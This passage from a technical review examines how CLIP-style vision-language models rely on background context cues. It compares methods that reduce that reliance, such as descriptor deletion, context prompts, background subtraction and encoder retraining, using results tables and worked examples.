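|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.280 | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| Truck on a ferry | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.265 |

Deleting the road descriptor causes an error on the first picture and corrects one on the second. Ordinary test sets contain many more pictures like the first, so average accuracy should fall, as it did for DCLIP and CuPL.

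In a few-shot method, the words also affect what the model learns. ArGue places the same learned vectors in front of every category name and attribute. If s_cj is the similarity between the picture and the text for category c with attribute j, the prediction is

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_j\exp(s_{cj}/\tau)}{\sum_k\sum_j\exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}$$

Because the formula adds exponentials, one well-matched phrase can make up most of the total. Suppose a truck has three attributes and "on a road" matches the picture 0.03 better than each of the other two. At a temperature of 0.01, that phrase supplies about 91% of the truck's total. It also has about 91% of the influence on how training raises the total, because the slope of the logarithm of a sum weights each term by its share of the sum. The learned vectors would then adapt mainly to a phrase about roads, and the model would reuse them for categories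 unrelated to roads.

This could explain why deletion helped on new categories even though their pictures showed the usual surroundings. It would also fit the estimated losses on pictures with context, if the benefit to training outweighed the loss of useful evidence. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting the words only during training or only when the model classifies new pictures.

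### Whether the descriptions do any work

Both deletion experiments are based on the assumption that the meaning of the words matters. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing DCLIP's descriptors with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters. The method, WaffleCLIP, adds these to the category name and averages the scores of 30 such texts. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32.

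| Text added to the category name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| Descriptors written for the category | 58.56 |
| The same random set of descriptors for every category | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| The category's descriptors with their words shuffled | 57.55 |
| Another category's descriptors | 55.03 |

Random text gave the same improvement as real descriptors. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, which makes each category's text vector less dependent on one wording. Adding random noise directly to the text vectors did not help, so the variation apparently has to come from the text itself.

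On three shifted versions of ImageNet, random text in the prompts gave higher accuracy than the descriptors. On ImageNet-A, random text raised accuracy from 29.63% to 31.52%, while the descriptors lowered it to 29.19%. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-Sketch, both raised accuracy, but random text raised it more.

The meaning of the descriptors still affects the predictions, since swapping them between categories lowered average accuracy to below that of plain CLIP. Accuracy fell by almost ten points on satellite images but barely changed on bird species, where it was 52.47% with the right descriptors and 52.52% with the wrong ones. Real descriptors also changed more answers than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A method's predictions can therefore depend on its descriptors even when they improve accuracy no more than random text does.

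Deleting "on a road" from DCLIP's prompts removes a context cue but also leaves fewer texts to average, which makes the zero-shot deletion result harder to interpret. Replacing each deleted phrase with random words would separate the two effects.

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (July 2026) ran the complementary test by removing the category name from the prompts. On ImageNet, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 55.3% with names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptors, and 15.5% with descriptors alone. On the four shifted variants, it scored between 8.6% and 17.9% with descriptors alone.

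The descriptors alone contain some information, since they do better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Many of them, such as "four legs", fit dozens of categories, but they could still help the model choose between two candidates once the name has ruled out most others. Even so, the collapse in accuracy without the name shows that the full prompt's accuracy is poor evidence that the model recognises objects by their listed parts.

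Gare and colleagues attribute the problem to the language model writing descriptors from a category's name without seeing any pictures. For example, it describes strawberries as red, although the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless drawings. They therefore ranked attributes by how well each one fitted labelled ImageNet pictures. With the same pool of phrases and five attributes per category, accuracy without category names in the prompts rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. Accuracy reached 45.5% with a larger vocabulary and no limit on the number of attributes, using 16 pictures per category.

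This remedy risks selecting context cues. If most of the trucks in the pictures stand on roads, "road" will rank high on the truck's list, as it can in CPL's vocabulary search. One result suggests that the selection does pick up peculiarities of the source pictures. Ranking the language model's full pool in this way raised accuracy to 18.1% on ImageNet but lowered it from 9.6% to 7.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

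Better attributes also did not make CLIP less sensitive to a misleading cue. Gare and colleagues' prompts, with names included, raised accuracy from 81.0% to 85.6% on photographs of fruit and vegetables, and from 51.3% to 55.1% on versions in unusual colours, such as purple lemons. The gap between the two sets stayed at about 30 points.

### Naming the context for every category

PerceptionCLIP (An et al.) adds the same context to the prompt for every category, whereas an attribute list adds "road" to the truck but not to the ship. The prompts become "a photo of a truck, on a road" and "a photo of a ship, on a road", so the extra words give neither label an obvious advantage.

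The user supplies a list of possible contexts, and CLIP estimates which of them apply. Write s(x,c,z) for the similarity between picture x and the text that names category c and context z. The first step calculates a probability for each context:

$$\hat P(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_c\exp\big(s(x,c,z)/(T\tau)\big)}{\sum_{z'}\sum_c\exp\big(s(x,c,z')/(T\tau)\big)}$$

Here τ is CLIP's usual temperature, which the paper's own formulas leave out, and T is an extra setting. A value of T above 1 makes the method less confident about the context. The second step classifies the picture under each context and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities:

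$$P(c\mid x,z)=\frac{\exp\big(s(x,c,z)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(s(x,k,z)/\tau\big)},\qquad \hat c=\arg\max_c\sum_z P(c\mid x,z)\,\hat P(z\mid x)$$

For example, if CLIP gives "on a road" a probability of 90% and "at sea" 10%, the category probabilities for "on a road" count nine times as much as those for "at sea".

An and colleagues suspect that naming the background reduces its influence on the match between picture and label. A simplified calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose the vector for the full text were just the sum of a category vector t_c and a context vector t_z, each of length one. With v as the picture's vector, also of length one, the similarity would be

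$$s(x,c,z)=\frac{v\cdot t_c+v\cdot t_z}{\sqrt{2+2\,t_c\cdot t_z}}$$

The context adds the same amount, v·t_z, to the numerator for every category. But the denominator is larger for a category whose name resembles the context, such as "waterbird" with "on water", which lowers its score.

Suppose a photo of a landbird over water has similarities of 0.27 to "waterbird", 0.26 to "landbird" and 0.25 to "on water" (the numbers in this example are invented). With only the bird names as prompts, the model would wrongly choose "waterbird". If "waterbird" and "landbird" have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to "on water", adding the "on water" vector to each name's vector changes their scores to 0.274 and 0.285, and the model correctly chooses "landbird". But the same change can overcorrect. If a photo of a waterbird had similarities of 0.29 to "waterbird", 0.26 to "landbird" and again 0.25 to "on water",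 the new scores would be 0.2846 and 0.2851, and the model would narrowly choose "landbird". CLIP's text encoder doesn't simply add vectors, so this is only an illustration.

### Correct, wrong and random contexts

To check whether the meaning of the context matters, An and colleagues altered the ImageNet test pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down, blurring them or adding fog. They then named the alteration in the prompt. For an upside-down picture, the correct context was "upside-down", the wrong one was "upright", and the random one was a meaningless string of characters. These are the average gains over the plain prompt:

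| Context in the prompt | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.16 |
| Wrong | 0.57 |
| Random characters | 0.64 |
| Inferred by CLIP | 1.17 |

About half of the benefit therefore came from simply having extra text, probably because each condition averaged three wordings, and the other half depended on the text being correct. Using context that CLIP inferred itself kept the full gain, although CLIP identified the alterations correctly only about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

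Random strings also accounted for a large share of the gain on ordinary ImageNet and its four variants. With lists for up to four kinds of context, PerceptionCLIP raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for random strings of the same length. The 2.9-point gain is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best value of T separately for each dataset.

Fog and blur affect every category alike, so these results are weak evidence about spurious cues. Waterbirds is a better test. An and colleagues first used two contexts, "on land" and "on water", then added others, such as "in forest", "in sky" and "on beach". The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

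| CLIP image encoder | No context | Two contexts | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 (90.5) | 16.1 (88.8) | 35.7 (90.3) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3 (87.3) | 66.1 (89.8) | 60.3 (78.6) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8 (87.3) | 16.1 (83.0) | 41.1 (85.8) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6 (90.6) | 44.9 (86.4) | 61.1 (87.7) |

The two contexts helped one model a great deal, hardly changed two and made one worse. The longer list raised worst-group accuracy for all four, by 13 to 20 points, but average accuracy fell, by almost nine points for ViT-B/32. Some worst-group figures are also based on few pictures. Judging by the percentages, the ResNet-50's worst group contained only 56 birds, so its gain is 11 more correct answers.

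Heat maps give more direct evidence that correct context words shift the model's focus toward the bird. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, the bird's share of the average heat-map intensity was 62.8% with no context in the prompt. It rose to 66.3% when the prompt named the correct background, but stayed between 62% and 63% with the wrong background or a random string. The shift therefore depended on the meaning of the words, but it was small, and the background still accounted for about a third of the intensity.

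## Training and correcting the model to ignore the cue

Correcting a model's reliance on a context cue can test whether the cue causes mistakes. If training a model to ignore roads makes it better at recognising trucks away from roads, roads were probably causing some of its mistakes. But most corrections also make other changes, such as adding training images, altering the prompt or retraining the image encoder, and any of these can raise accuracy without reducing the influence of roads.

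### Giving the cue its own category

Even after "road" is deleted from a truck's description, a few-shot method can still learn to associate roads with trucks from its training pictures. To address this, Tian and colleagues developed Spurious Attribute Shielding, which gives each cue its own category. If "streetlight" is a spurious attribute of "vehicle", the model receives pictures of streetlights and learns to tell them apart from vehicles.

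ChatGPT writes five prompts for each cue, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. The researchers keep the 16 pictures that best match the cue, because an unrelated object, such as a tent in a snowy forest, could become a new shortcut.

Let J_c be the set of cues for category c, and let D_c contain the labelled pictures of c and the generated pictures of its cues. The added loss is

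$$\mathcal L_{\text{pse}}=-\sum_c \mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_c}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x,y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\in J_c\cup\{c\}}\exp\big(s(x,j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{tot}}=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pse}}$$

where L_ce is the adaptation method's usual loss and λ sets the weight of the new one. The 2.5-point gain on new categories reported earlier came with λ = 2. With λ = 20, accuracy on base categories fell by 1.7 points.

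Suppose a generated picture of an empty road scores 0.25 for "road" and 0.24 for "truck". If these are the only two labels, "truck" gets a probability of 27% at the usual temperature. Training is meant to reduce this probability, which can happen through a lower truck score or a higher road score. The comparison leaves out other labels such as "container ship", so reducing the probability doesn't guarantee that a road will add less to the truck's lead over the ship.

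### Gains where the cue is absent

The counter group, made up of test pictures that lack their category's spurious attributes, provides a more direct test. The table gives the percentage accuracy of PromptSRC and two other prompt-tuning methods.

| Method and dataset | Full test set, before | Full test set, after | Counter group, before | Counter group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSRC, ImageNet | 72.46 | 73.82 | 63.06 | 68.55 |
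| PromptSRC, pets | 87.51 | 88.27 | 74.08 | 77.17 |
| PromptSRC, aircraft | 39.72 | 39.54 | 21.35 | 26.43 |
| TCP, ImageNet | 71.54 | 72.81 | 60.17 | 64.50 |
| CPL, ImageNet | 69.08 | 70.15 | 64.75 | 67.98 |

Across all nine combinations of method and dataset, accuracy rose by 3.1 to 5.5 points on the counter group and changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points on the full test set. A general improvement in the model would have raised both by similar amounts, so this is good evidence that the cues had been reducing accuracy on the counter group.

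For PromptSRC on ImageNet, a 5.3-point difference between the two sets remained. The training may have only partly weakened the cues, or this difference may come from the counter group's different mix of categories.

Accuracy probably fell where the cues were present, as it did when Tian and colleagues deleted context words. For PromptSRC, the same rough calculation implies a loss of about 1.1 points on ImageNet pictures with a cue and 5.9 points on aircraft. The calculation gives a loss for all nine combinations, though some are close to zero.

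### Whether extra pictures explain the gain

Shielding adds training pictures, and extra pictures might help regardless of what they show, so Tian and colleagues compared it with other ways of adding pictures. The table gives the average for three adaptation methods, apparently of accuracy on new categories.

| Training pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 real pictures per category | 72.94 |
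| 16 real, plus 16 generated pictures of the object | 73.53 |
| 32 real | 74.34 |
| 16 real, plus copies with the object masked, as an extra category | 73.67 |
| 16 real, plus copies with the object replaced by scenery, as an extra category | 75.60 |
| 16 real, plus generated pictures of the cues, as extra categories | 76.36 |

Pictures of the cues raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for generated pictures of the object and 1.4 for twice as many real pictures. So the gain doesn't come simply from having more pictures of the object or from the style of generated pictures.

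The comparison doesn't show that the extra categories have to be cues. Generated trucks joined the existing truck category, whereas generated roads formed a new one, and learning to distinguish more categories might help regardless of what they contain. Adding an unrelated extra category for trucks, such as generated teapots, would test this. The amounts of data may also have differed. Tian and colleagues say they matched them, but the accuracies are identical to those of their standard setup, which has 16 pictures for every cue. If they used that setup, a category with four cues would have had 64 extra pictures.

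The copies with the object replaced by scenery gave 78% of the full gain without requiring a list of cues. Because these copies still show the road, the result fits the view that context does harm, but it also suggests that showing the scene without the object matters more than naming each cue. Masking the object was much less effective. Tian and colleagues suggest that masked pictures look unnatural and introduce new shortcuts. Masking a truck also leaves its outline visible, which makes the picture a poor example of a scene without a truck.

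### Subtracting the background's score

Other corrections leave the model's weights unchanged and need no extra training images. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates how CLIP would score the background by itself and subtracts part of that score.

They treat the picture's vector as a sum of contributions v_j from its patches. A patch counts as background to the extent that it matches none of the categories:

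$$w_j=1-\max_c\,\sigma\big(s(v_j,c)\big),\qquad z=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1, and z is the estimated background vector. The corrected score is

$$s'(x,c)=s(x,c)-\beta\,s(z,c)$$

where β sets how much to subtract. In the ferry example, the truck label scored 0.260 and the ship label 0.265. Suppose the background alone scores 0.18 for the truck and 0.22 for the ship. With β = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.170 and 0.155, so the model correctly chooses "truck".

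A second step estimates an object vector o in a similar way and mixes it with other scenes z_m:

$$o_m=\alpha\,o+(1-\alpha)\,z_m$$

The method scores each mixture, subtracts part of the new scene's own score, and averages the results. The final score combines this average with s′. The scenes can come from a collection of photographs, other test pictures or text descriptions. Unlike PerceptionCLIP, the method doesn't need a correct description of the picture's context.

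On Waterbirds, a CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 52.5% to between 80.8% and 85.7%, depending on the source of the scenes, and its average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 91% or 92%. The content of the scenes mattered, since with random vectors in their place, a ViT-B/16's average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 59.9%.

The results on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with controlled surroundings, are harder to interpret causally. With scenes from text descriptions, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 48.0% when the background was unusual, but also from 82.0% to 89.6% when the car had its usual surroundings. Weakening a helpful cue should not have raised accuracy in the second case, so some of the improvement must have another source, perhaps a clearer representation of the car.

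The method also relies on CLIP to separate the object from the background. If CLIP associates roads with trucks strongly enough, a patch of road will match "truck" and the method will treat it as part of the object.

### Choosing the prompt with the widest gap

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, change only the sentence around the category name. They try 80 prompt templates on each picture and calculate a separation score for each template:

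$$\text{separation}_j(x)=\max_c s_j(x,c)-\min_c s_j(x,c)$$

where s_j is the similarity under template j. The model then classifies the picture using the template with the highest separation.

They argue that a template affected by a spurious cue gives the categories similar scores, while a less affected one gives them more distinct scores. But in their own theorem, a biased model strongly favours the wrong category, which would also produce a wide gap. Suppose a landbird over water scores 0.262 for "landbird" and 0.260 for "waterbird" with one template, and 0.240 and 0.255 with another. The method picks the second template because its gap is wider, and so misclassifies the bird as a waterbird.

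Selecting the template by its separation score raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%, averaged over five models. Picking a template at random gave 40.1%, so about two fifths of the gain came from replacing the default template with any other. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, the selected template scored 41.3%, lower than the 45.8% from random selection. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the average rose from 75.3% to 80.6%, while random selection gave 74.9%. The separation score is calculated without reference to the background, so these gains are weak evidence about how the background affected the models' predictions.

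### Making the background uninformative

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, adjust the prompt separately for each test picture. They first extract a picture x_e of the background, then tune the vectors around the category names until the model gives every category about the same probability for it. With K categories, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_e=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(k\mid x_e)\log\big(K\,P(k\mid x_e)\big)$$

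If the model sees an empty beach and assigns "crab" a probability of 90% and "spider" 10%, the loss is 0.37. The loss falls to zero when both probabilities are 50%. The model then uses the tuned prompt to classify the original picture.

The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds and on two sets of generated pictures that place animals in unexpected settings, such as spiders on beaches. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32, with average accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

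| Dataset | Original CLIP | Background masked | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.0 (67.7) | 51.5 (72.0) | 65.3 (78.2) |
| Camels and deer | 66.4 (83.2) | 87.2 (93.6) | 91.6 (95.7) |
| Spiders and crabs | 42.0 (66.0) | 90.4 (91.4) | 94.7 (95.3) |

The clearest evidence that the background causes errors is in the middle column, where masking it raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points while leaving the spider and the prompt unchanged. This gain doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, since the researchers chose animals that CLIP tends to confuse and settings likely to mislead it.

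Prompt tuning added another 4 to 14 points. Some of this gain may not come from ignoring the background, because the method also trains the model to predict confidently from the object and uses altered copies of the picture.

In these tests, a segmentation model outlined the background, but the method can instead use patches from the corners of the picture or pictures of unrelated things. Combining the two raised average accuracy from 25.8% to 40.5% on difficult categories from three other datasets. These tests did not compare usual and unusual backgrounds.

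### Training the encoder on changing backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrain the image encoder so that an object has nearly the same vector on any background. Their starting point is that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. For an object a, a background b and a picture ab that combines them, they measure

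$$S=\cos\big(v_{ab},\,v_a+v_b\big)$$

Across 300,000 combinations, S averaged 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model with the same two-encoder design. The average was 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. Some of this similarity arises regardless of what the images show, because CLIP's image vectors all point in roughly the same direction. If every pair of vectors had a cosine of 0.5, even a picture unrelated to the object or the background would score 0.58.

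The method pastes an object onto K random backgrounds and averages the resulting vectors. If the vectors are sums, the average is approximately

$$a\approx v_{\text{object}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

As K grows, the second term approaches the average background, which is the same for every object and so can't help distinguish between them. The researchers scale this average to length one and call it the object's anchor. They then paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the encoder f to minimise

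$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=1-\cos\big(f(\hat x),a\big)$$

where x̂ is one of the new pictures.

The encoder was tested by training a linear classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so half its birds were on the unusual background. A second version of the training set had 95% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

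| CLIP image encoder | 95% on usual background | 100% on usual background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 (79.8) | 24.5 (62.4) |
| Trained on the same pasted pictures with category labels | 82.7 (91.1) | 71.4 (86.7) |
| Trained with anchors | 92.1 (94.3) | 91.8 (94.2) |

Some other corrections fail when the training data has no examples that break the correlation. Group DRO, for example, gives the most weight to the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set had no birds on unusual backgrounds.

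The control in the middle row of the table used the same pictures and computing budget as the anchor method. It achieved about 70% of the anchor method's gain in the 100% test, so seeing birds on many backgrounds accounts for much of the improvement. The advantage of the anchors also depends on the starting model. With OpenAI's CLIP, the control reached 87.4% and the anchor method 91.1%.

The linear structure seems to matter less for Waterbirds than the method's rationale suggests. Anchors made from a single background, with no averaging, still gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.1%. Replacing the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, gave 90.2%. But the random vectors failed on CounterAnimal's ordinary photographs, with 11.7% on one pair of birds and 7.1% on another. Training many backgrounds towards one vector is therefore enough for Waterbirds,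 but meaningful anchors are important for transfer to new pictures.

Waterbirds is also an easy test for this method because the encoder was trained on birds and scenes from the same collections used to build the dataset. In a harder test on vehicles, the classifier learned from cars on grass and trucks on water, and the pictures used to train the encoder with anchors included no trucks. Worst-group accuracy was still about 30 points higher than with the original encoder.

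### Comparing the corrections

Corrections can also work without anyone identifying the cue beforehand, if the training set contains exceptions to it. The method in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) first trains CLIP's final layer and collects the pictures it misclassifies. It then adjusts the layer to move each of these pictures' representations towards the centre of its own category and away from the others. On Waterbirds, many of the misclassified pictures are likely to show birds on unusual backgrounds, so the method can find these exceptions without background labels.

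The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The starting point is a linear classifier for the two methods that train on labelled birds, and zero-shot CLIP for the others. RoboShot, an earlier method, uses a language model to suggest misleading cues, then removes the matching directions from the picture's vector.

| Correction | Before | After | Information about the cue |
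|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt selection, ViT-L/14 | 27.6 (88.6) | 47.8 (90.2) | None |
| RoboShot, ViT-L/14 | 27.6 (88.6) | 48.1 (79.8) | Cues suggested by a language model |
| Spurious Feature Eraser, ViT-L/14 | 32.9 (83.7) | 58.9 (87.8) | Outline of the background |
| Counterfactual calibration, ViT-L/14, scenes from other test pictures | 52.5 (75.7) | 85.7 (90.7) | None |
| Anchors, ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 51.3 (74.5) | 72.1 (87.3) | The cue is the background; object outlines |
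| You and colleagues' recalibration | 65.9 (97.6) | 88.2 (96.7) | None, but labelled birds |
| Spurious Attribute Shielding | 65.9 (97.6) | 89.7 (96.3) | Cues that GPT-4V finds in labelled pictures |

The table can't reliably rank the methods because their starting points for the same ViT-L/14 design differ by almost 25 points. The averages aren't comparable either. If the four groups counted equally, a worst group at 65.9% would limit the average to 91.5%, so the reported 97.6% must give extra weight to groups on which the classifier does well, probably birds on their usual backgrounds. Counterfactual calibration has the largest gain among the zero-shot methods and doesn't require naming the cue.

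Spurious Attribute Shielding scored only 1.5 points higher on the worst group than the method of You and colleagues. This suggests that identifying the cue adds little when the training set already contains counterexamples and one cue dominates.

Other methods depend more heavily on knowing the cue. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses background labels to divide the training pictures. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses prompts that name land and water backgrounds. Choosing a method's settings can also require knowing the cue. *SAGE* (2026), a different method from Ye and colleagues' SAGE, notes that some methods train without background labels but still need a validation set with equal numbers from each group. Someone with an unfamiliar photo collection may not be able to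 assemble such a set.

### What the model loses when context was useful

Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on how often the cue appears. With PromptSRC on ImageNet, Spurious Attribute Shielding raises accuracy by an estimated 5.5 points on pictures without a cue and lowers it by 1.1 on those with one. It would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 83% of the pictures contained a cue. For aircraft, the estimated gain is 5.1 points and the loss 5.9, so the break-even share is only 46%. About 48% of the aircraft pictures contain a cue, which is why the correction slightly lowered accuracy on the full test set.

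Subtracting the background has the same disadvantage. Suppose a truck on a road scores 0.270 for "truck" and 0.250 for "container ship", and the road alone scores 0.21 and 0.18. Subtracting half the road's scores (β = 0.5) reduces the truck's lead from 0.020 to 0.005 and its probability from 88% to 62%. If the truck were partly hidden, the correction could cause an error. Peng and colleagues try to limit this loss by subtracting the background's separate score instead of masking the scene, which keeps evidence that appears only when the object and scene occur together.

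Spurious Feature Eraser also lowered average accuracy for BLIP-2, from 57.7% to 55.6%, while raising worst-group accuracy from 28.2% to 34.7%.

Zaazou and Thomas measured a much larger loss when they tested their retrained encoder on scene recognition. Average zero-shot accuracy over the 24 kinds of scene they list fell from 89% to 27%. Accuracy fell from 81% to 1% for oceans and from 93% to 0% for classrooms. The encoder had learned to ignore these backgrounds around birds, but it also failed to recognise them without a bird. They recommend the method for tasks such as identifying wildlife from camera traps, where the background changes from site to site, and advise against it when the setting helps to identify the object, as with a stop sign on a street.

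## Whether larger and newer models depend less on context

Most of the experiments described so far used small or medium-sized CLIP models. Larger ones are usually more accurate, including on pictures with unusual backgrounds. It is harder to tell whether they depend less on context, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind also makes fewer that involve the background.

### Size and training data on CounterAnimal

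A CLIP model's name gives its size and the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. ViT-B/16 is a base-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and the letters L, H, G and bigG stand for larger sizes. Wang and colleagues took models of several sizes, all trained on the web collection LAION-2B, and tested them on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals against easy and hard backgrounds. The first three columns give their results in per cent and percentage points, and the last gives an odds ratio calculated from those results.

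| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 2.40 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 2.36 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74 | 73.13 | 12.61 | 2.21 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.81 | 73.32 | 13.49 | 2.39 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 2.11 |

The gap falls by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, and OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to this shortcut.

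But a gap in points also depends on how accurate the model is overall. One CLIP model, trained on a tiny sample of web pictures, recognised 0.02% of the easy pictures and 0.01% of the hard ones. Its gap of 0.01 points is the smallest in the study, but only because the model recognised almost nothing. High accuracy can also shrink a gap, as noted earlier, and the odds ratio allows for this:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{A_{\text{easy}}/(1-A_{\text{easy}})}{A_{\text{hard}}/(1-A_{\text{hard}})}$$

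If a change of background shifts the model's decisions by a fixed amount, this ratio stays roughly constant as accuracy rises. It fell only from 2.40 to 2.11. If it had stayed at 2.40, the largest model's gap would have been 13.0 points, so higher overall accuracy can account for about 7 of the 9.4 points by which the gap shrank. Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment, comparing each model's accuracy on hard pictures with the level predicted from its accuracy on easy ones, and report that larger models still did better. Larger models seem to depend less on context, but the difference is smaller than the raw gaps suggest.

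Better prompts also reduce the apparent advantage of larger models. With OpenAI's 80 templates, the gap was 15.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.8 for ViT-H/14, a difference of 5.1 points, compared with 7.4 with a single template.

Among models trained on ImageNet labels, the gap was larger for ViT-L/16 (11.1 points) than for the smaller transformer, ViT-B/16 (10.0 points). ViT-L/16 was also slightly less accurate on the easy pictures, so here too the more accurate model had the smaller gap.

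More training data made little difference by itself. For ViT-L/14, going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as many images, reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 16.0. The gap was smaller with filtered datasets, at 10.2 points for DFN-2B and 9.4 for DataComp-1B. But the odds ratio was 2.37 for DFN-2B, about the same as for LAION-2B, and 2.10 for DataComp-1B. Filtering therefore made both models more accurate, but only DataComp-1B clearly reduced the effect of the background after accounting for accuracy.

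### Large models and small objects

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on COVAR, the set of objects that an image editor placed in 20 settings, and used heat maps to estimate what share of errors the background caused. The table covers the versions in which the object is smaller. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background's share of errors. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Share of errors that were background-driven | Background-driven errors among all pictures |
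|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 28.3 | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 30.1 | 35.5 | 24.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 31.0 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 33.5 | 32.7 | 21.7 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 32.6 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 39.3 | 30.4 | 18.5 |
| SigLIP 2, SO400M/14 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 26.7 |

Even the most accurate model got more than 60% of these pictures wrong, and the background drove about 30% of its errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size is not enough to prevent such errors. The results in the last column are slightly better for large models. Among the three trained on LAION-2B, background-driven errors fell from 24.8% of all pictures to 21.7% as model size increased. When the objects kept their original size, these errors stayed between 6.5% and 6.8% regardless of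 model size.

SigLIP 2 is one of the newer designs in the table and has the second-highest accuracy, but the background drove 25.3% of its errors at the original object size, compared with 15% to 18% for the other models. This is evidence against the idea that newer models steadily depend less on context, although the heat-map method may work differently on SigLIP 2.

Small objects are a problem for other kinds of model too. *Corner Cases* placed objects of different sizes at different positions on various backgrounds and found that most of the networks it tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre.

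Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background. For models trained on DataComp-1B, the share of background-driven errors on shrunken objects was 50.7% with patches 32 pixels wide and 30.5% with patches 16 pixels wide. However, larger patches make the heat map more likely to group a small object with the ground around it. OpenAI's models differed much less, at 38.2% compared with 33.9%, and the order reversed when the object kept its original size.

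### A study of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It covers 194 public models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on three zero-shot tasks. These include ordinary ImageNet classification and recognising blond hair in CelebA portraits, where gender was the misleading cue.

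The third, UrbanCars, has two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. Each composite picture shows an urban or country type of car on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, for eight combinations in all. To keep the cues out of the text, Sarridis and colleagues described the urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan", and the country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup".

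They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely a model's rank on each task followed its rank in size or training data. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. CelebA and UrbanCars results are for worst-group accuracy.

| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
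| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models tend to do better on ImageNet, but model size predicts almost nothing about performance on UrbanCars. High ImageNet accuracy also predicts it poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

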